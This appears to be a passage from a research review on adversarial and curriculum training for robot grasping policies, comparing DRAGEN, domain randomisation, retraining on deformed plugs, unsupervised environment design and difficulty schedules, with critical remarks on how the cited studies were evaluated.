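The simulated differences are larger than variation between training runs would explain. On the real arm, the DRAGEN policies failed 4 times in 120 attempts, compared with 12 failures for domain randomisation and 19 without added objects. DRAGEN's advantage over domain randomisation is suggestive, and its advantage over training without added objects is too large to be chance. Policies from all three methods failed on a wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper's opening, and more training would probably not have helped.

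DRAGEN's shapes are also more realistic than the alternatives, which could account for part of its advantage. Adding random or EGAD shapes made the policies slightly worse on the training objects than adding nothing. A good control is to change the 128 numbers at random by a similar amount, which keeps the shapes fairly realistic but doesn't seek out hard ones. Ren and Majumdar ran this control only on a different task, swinging up a pendulum that carries a camera. With backdrops showing the handwritten digit 6, the policy scored 0.73 with no added images, 0.76 with random changes and 0.84 with DRAGEN. Most of DRAGEN's gain there came from the search for hard cases, and the same test would be worth running on grasping.

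### Retraining on the shapes that broke the policy

Goel and colleagues trained the policies further on the original USB plug and the deformed versions that their simulated search had found. They trained two copies of the policy without a camera on one deformed shape each, and the policy with a point cloud on five. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Policy | Deformed plugs | Original plug |
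|---|---|---|
| No camera, first shape | 25.0% → 87.8% | 96% → 87.5% |
| No camera, second shape | 45.0% → 93.8% | 96% → 96% |
| Point cloud, five shapes | 31.3% → 81.3% | 86% → 87.3% |

The success rates with the printed plugs on the real arm were similar, at 90% and 82.5%. Goel and colleagues tested each copy only on the deformed shape it had trained on and on the original plug. These results show that the policy could learn those shapes, but not whether it could handle a new deformed plug. They could easily have tested each copy on the other's plug, since both plugs were already printed.

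For the first shape, performance on the original plug fell by 8.5 points in simulation, although Goel and colleagues describe it as preserved. With 128 attempts per test, the drop is probably real. This policy can't tell the two plugs apart, so it has to find one movement that suits both, and that compromise may have caused the drop.

### Opponents that are too strong

A robot learns from an opponent only if some of the robot's choices survive better than others. If Pinto and colleagues' opponent could break every successful grasp, all of those grasps would get the label $1-\alpha$, and if it could break none, they would all get 1. Either way, the label wouldn't separate firm grasps from weak ones. In their experiments, the opponent broke about a fifth of the successful grasps by shaking and just under a third by snatching, so there were plenty of both firm and weak grasps.

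The search for generated objects can produce shapes that can't be picked up. DRAGEN's cost doesn't prevent this, because the friction a grasp needs rises both when the policy chooses a bad grasp and when the object has no good one. The only protection is the limit on how far the search can change each object. In the pendulum task, letting the predicted cost rise by 20% of its range gave a score of 0.84. The score was 0.65 at 40% and 0.51 at 50%, both worse than training with no generated images.

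Researchers who train game-playing and navigation agents have studied this problem under the name unsupervised environment design. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes it as a game between an adversary that proposes tasks and a student that tries to solve them. One score for the adversary is the student's regret, which is zero for impossible tasks, so the adversary gains nothing by proposing them. Another is learnability, for which a simple formula is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the student's success rate. It is zero for tasks the student always or never solves and highest at a 50% success rate.

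*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes one way to run such a game. The program stores the tasks with the highest estimated regret, trains the student on them, edits them at random to make similar ones, and updates its estimates. The same loop could work on object meshes. Calculating regret in grasping requires $M(O)$, the quality of the best available grasp, which takes a lot of computation to find. But $M(O)$ depends only on the object and the gripper, so the program would need to compute it only once per shape, however often the policy changed.

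There are only limited theoretical guarantees that these games converge. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) write in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the guarantees for earlier methods applied only if training converged. Their method provably converges when the game is zero-sum, and it beat earlier methods in two of three test environments. GraspARL's game is not zero-sum, so the proof wouldn't cover it.

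Much recent work on manipulation raises the difficulty on a schedule instead of using opponents. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) finds that curricula for dexterous manipulation either relax the physics or tighten the tolerances. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), for example, the simulated fingertips start with a friction coefficient of 2.5 to 3.0, far higher than in reality. The coefficient falls towards a final range of 0.3 to 1.2 when the policy reaches enough of its last 500 goals, and rises again when it reaches too few.

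Starting training with easy cases can greatly raise the success rate. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), a simulated hand learned to move a hexagonal prism to a target position and orientation. Training on the full range of targets from the start gave a success rate of 6.2%, while an adaptive curriculum raised it to 59.5%. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also advises continuing to train on some earlier cases so that the policy doesn't forget them. GraspARL's collection of old plate controllers serves a similar purpose.

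A difficulty schedule is safer than an adversary, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as difficult, so it won't expose weaknesses that nobody thought of. *RobotAPO* (2026) uses an adversary but limits its influence by training without it first and then mixing only a little of its output into successful examples. However, the model it trains generates videos of manipulation rather than controlling a robot.

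### Unseen objects and other attacks

Gains from training against an opponent can carry over to new objects. The best evidence comes from DRAGEN, which was tested on 205 simulated and 40 real objects. Pinto and colleagues' results on ten objects also suggest this. Goel's later thesis reports better grasping of held-out objects after retraining Contact-GraspNet on generated deformations. Duan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested only the objects they had trained on.

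None of these teams tested a trained robot against a different kind of attack from the one used in training. Training against shaking might well help with AdvGrasp's reshaped objects, since a grasp that survives shaking can probably tolerate a slight tilt in the surface. Someone could check this by attacking grasps from Pinto and colleagues' two networks with equally large deformations and comparing how many fail.

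There is much less reason to expect shaking to protect against printed patches. It changes an image's label but not the image itself, so the network isn't trained on strange patterns. Retraining an encoder on patches, however, does nothing to make a grasp firmer. One such defence also helped against two attacks it wasn't trained on, but both of those used patches too.

Even against the same attack, a high score on old cases may be misleading, because retraining can shift a weakness to new cases. Repeating the search on the retrained policy with the same budget tests for this. If Goel and colleagues' search then found another plug that the retrained policy inserted only a quarter of the time, the policy would have learned to handle one shape but would be about as fragile as before.
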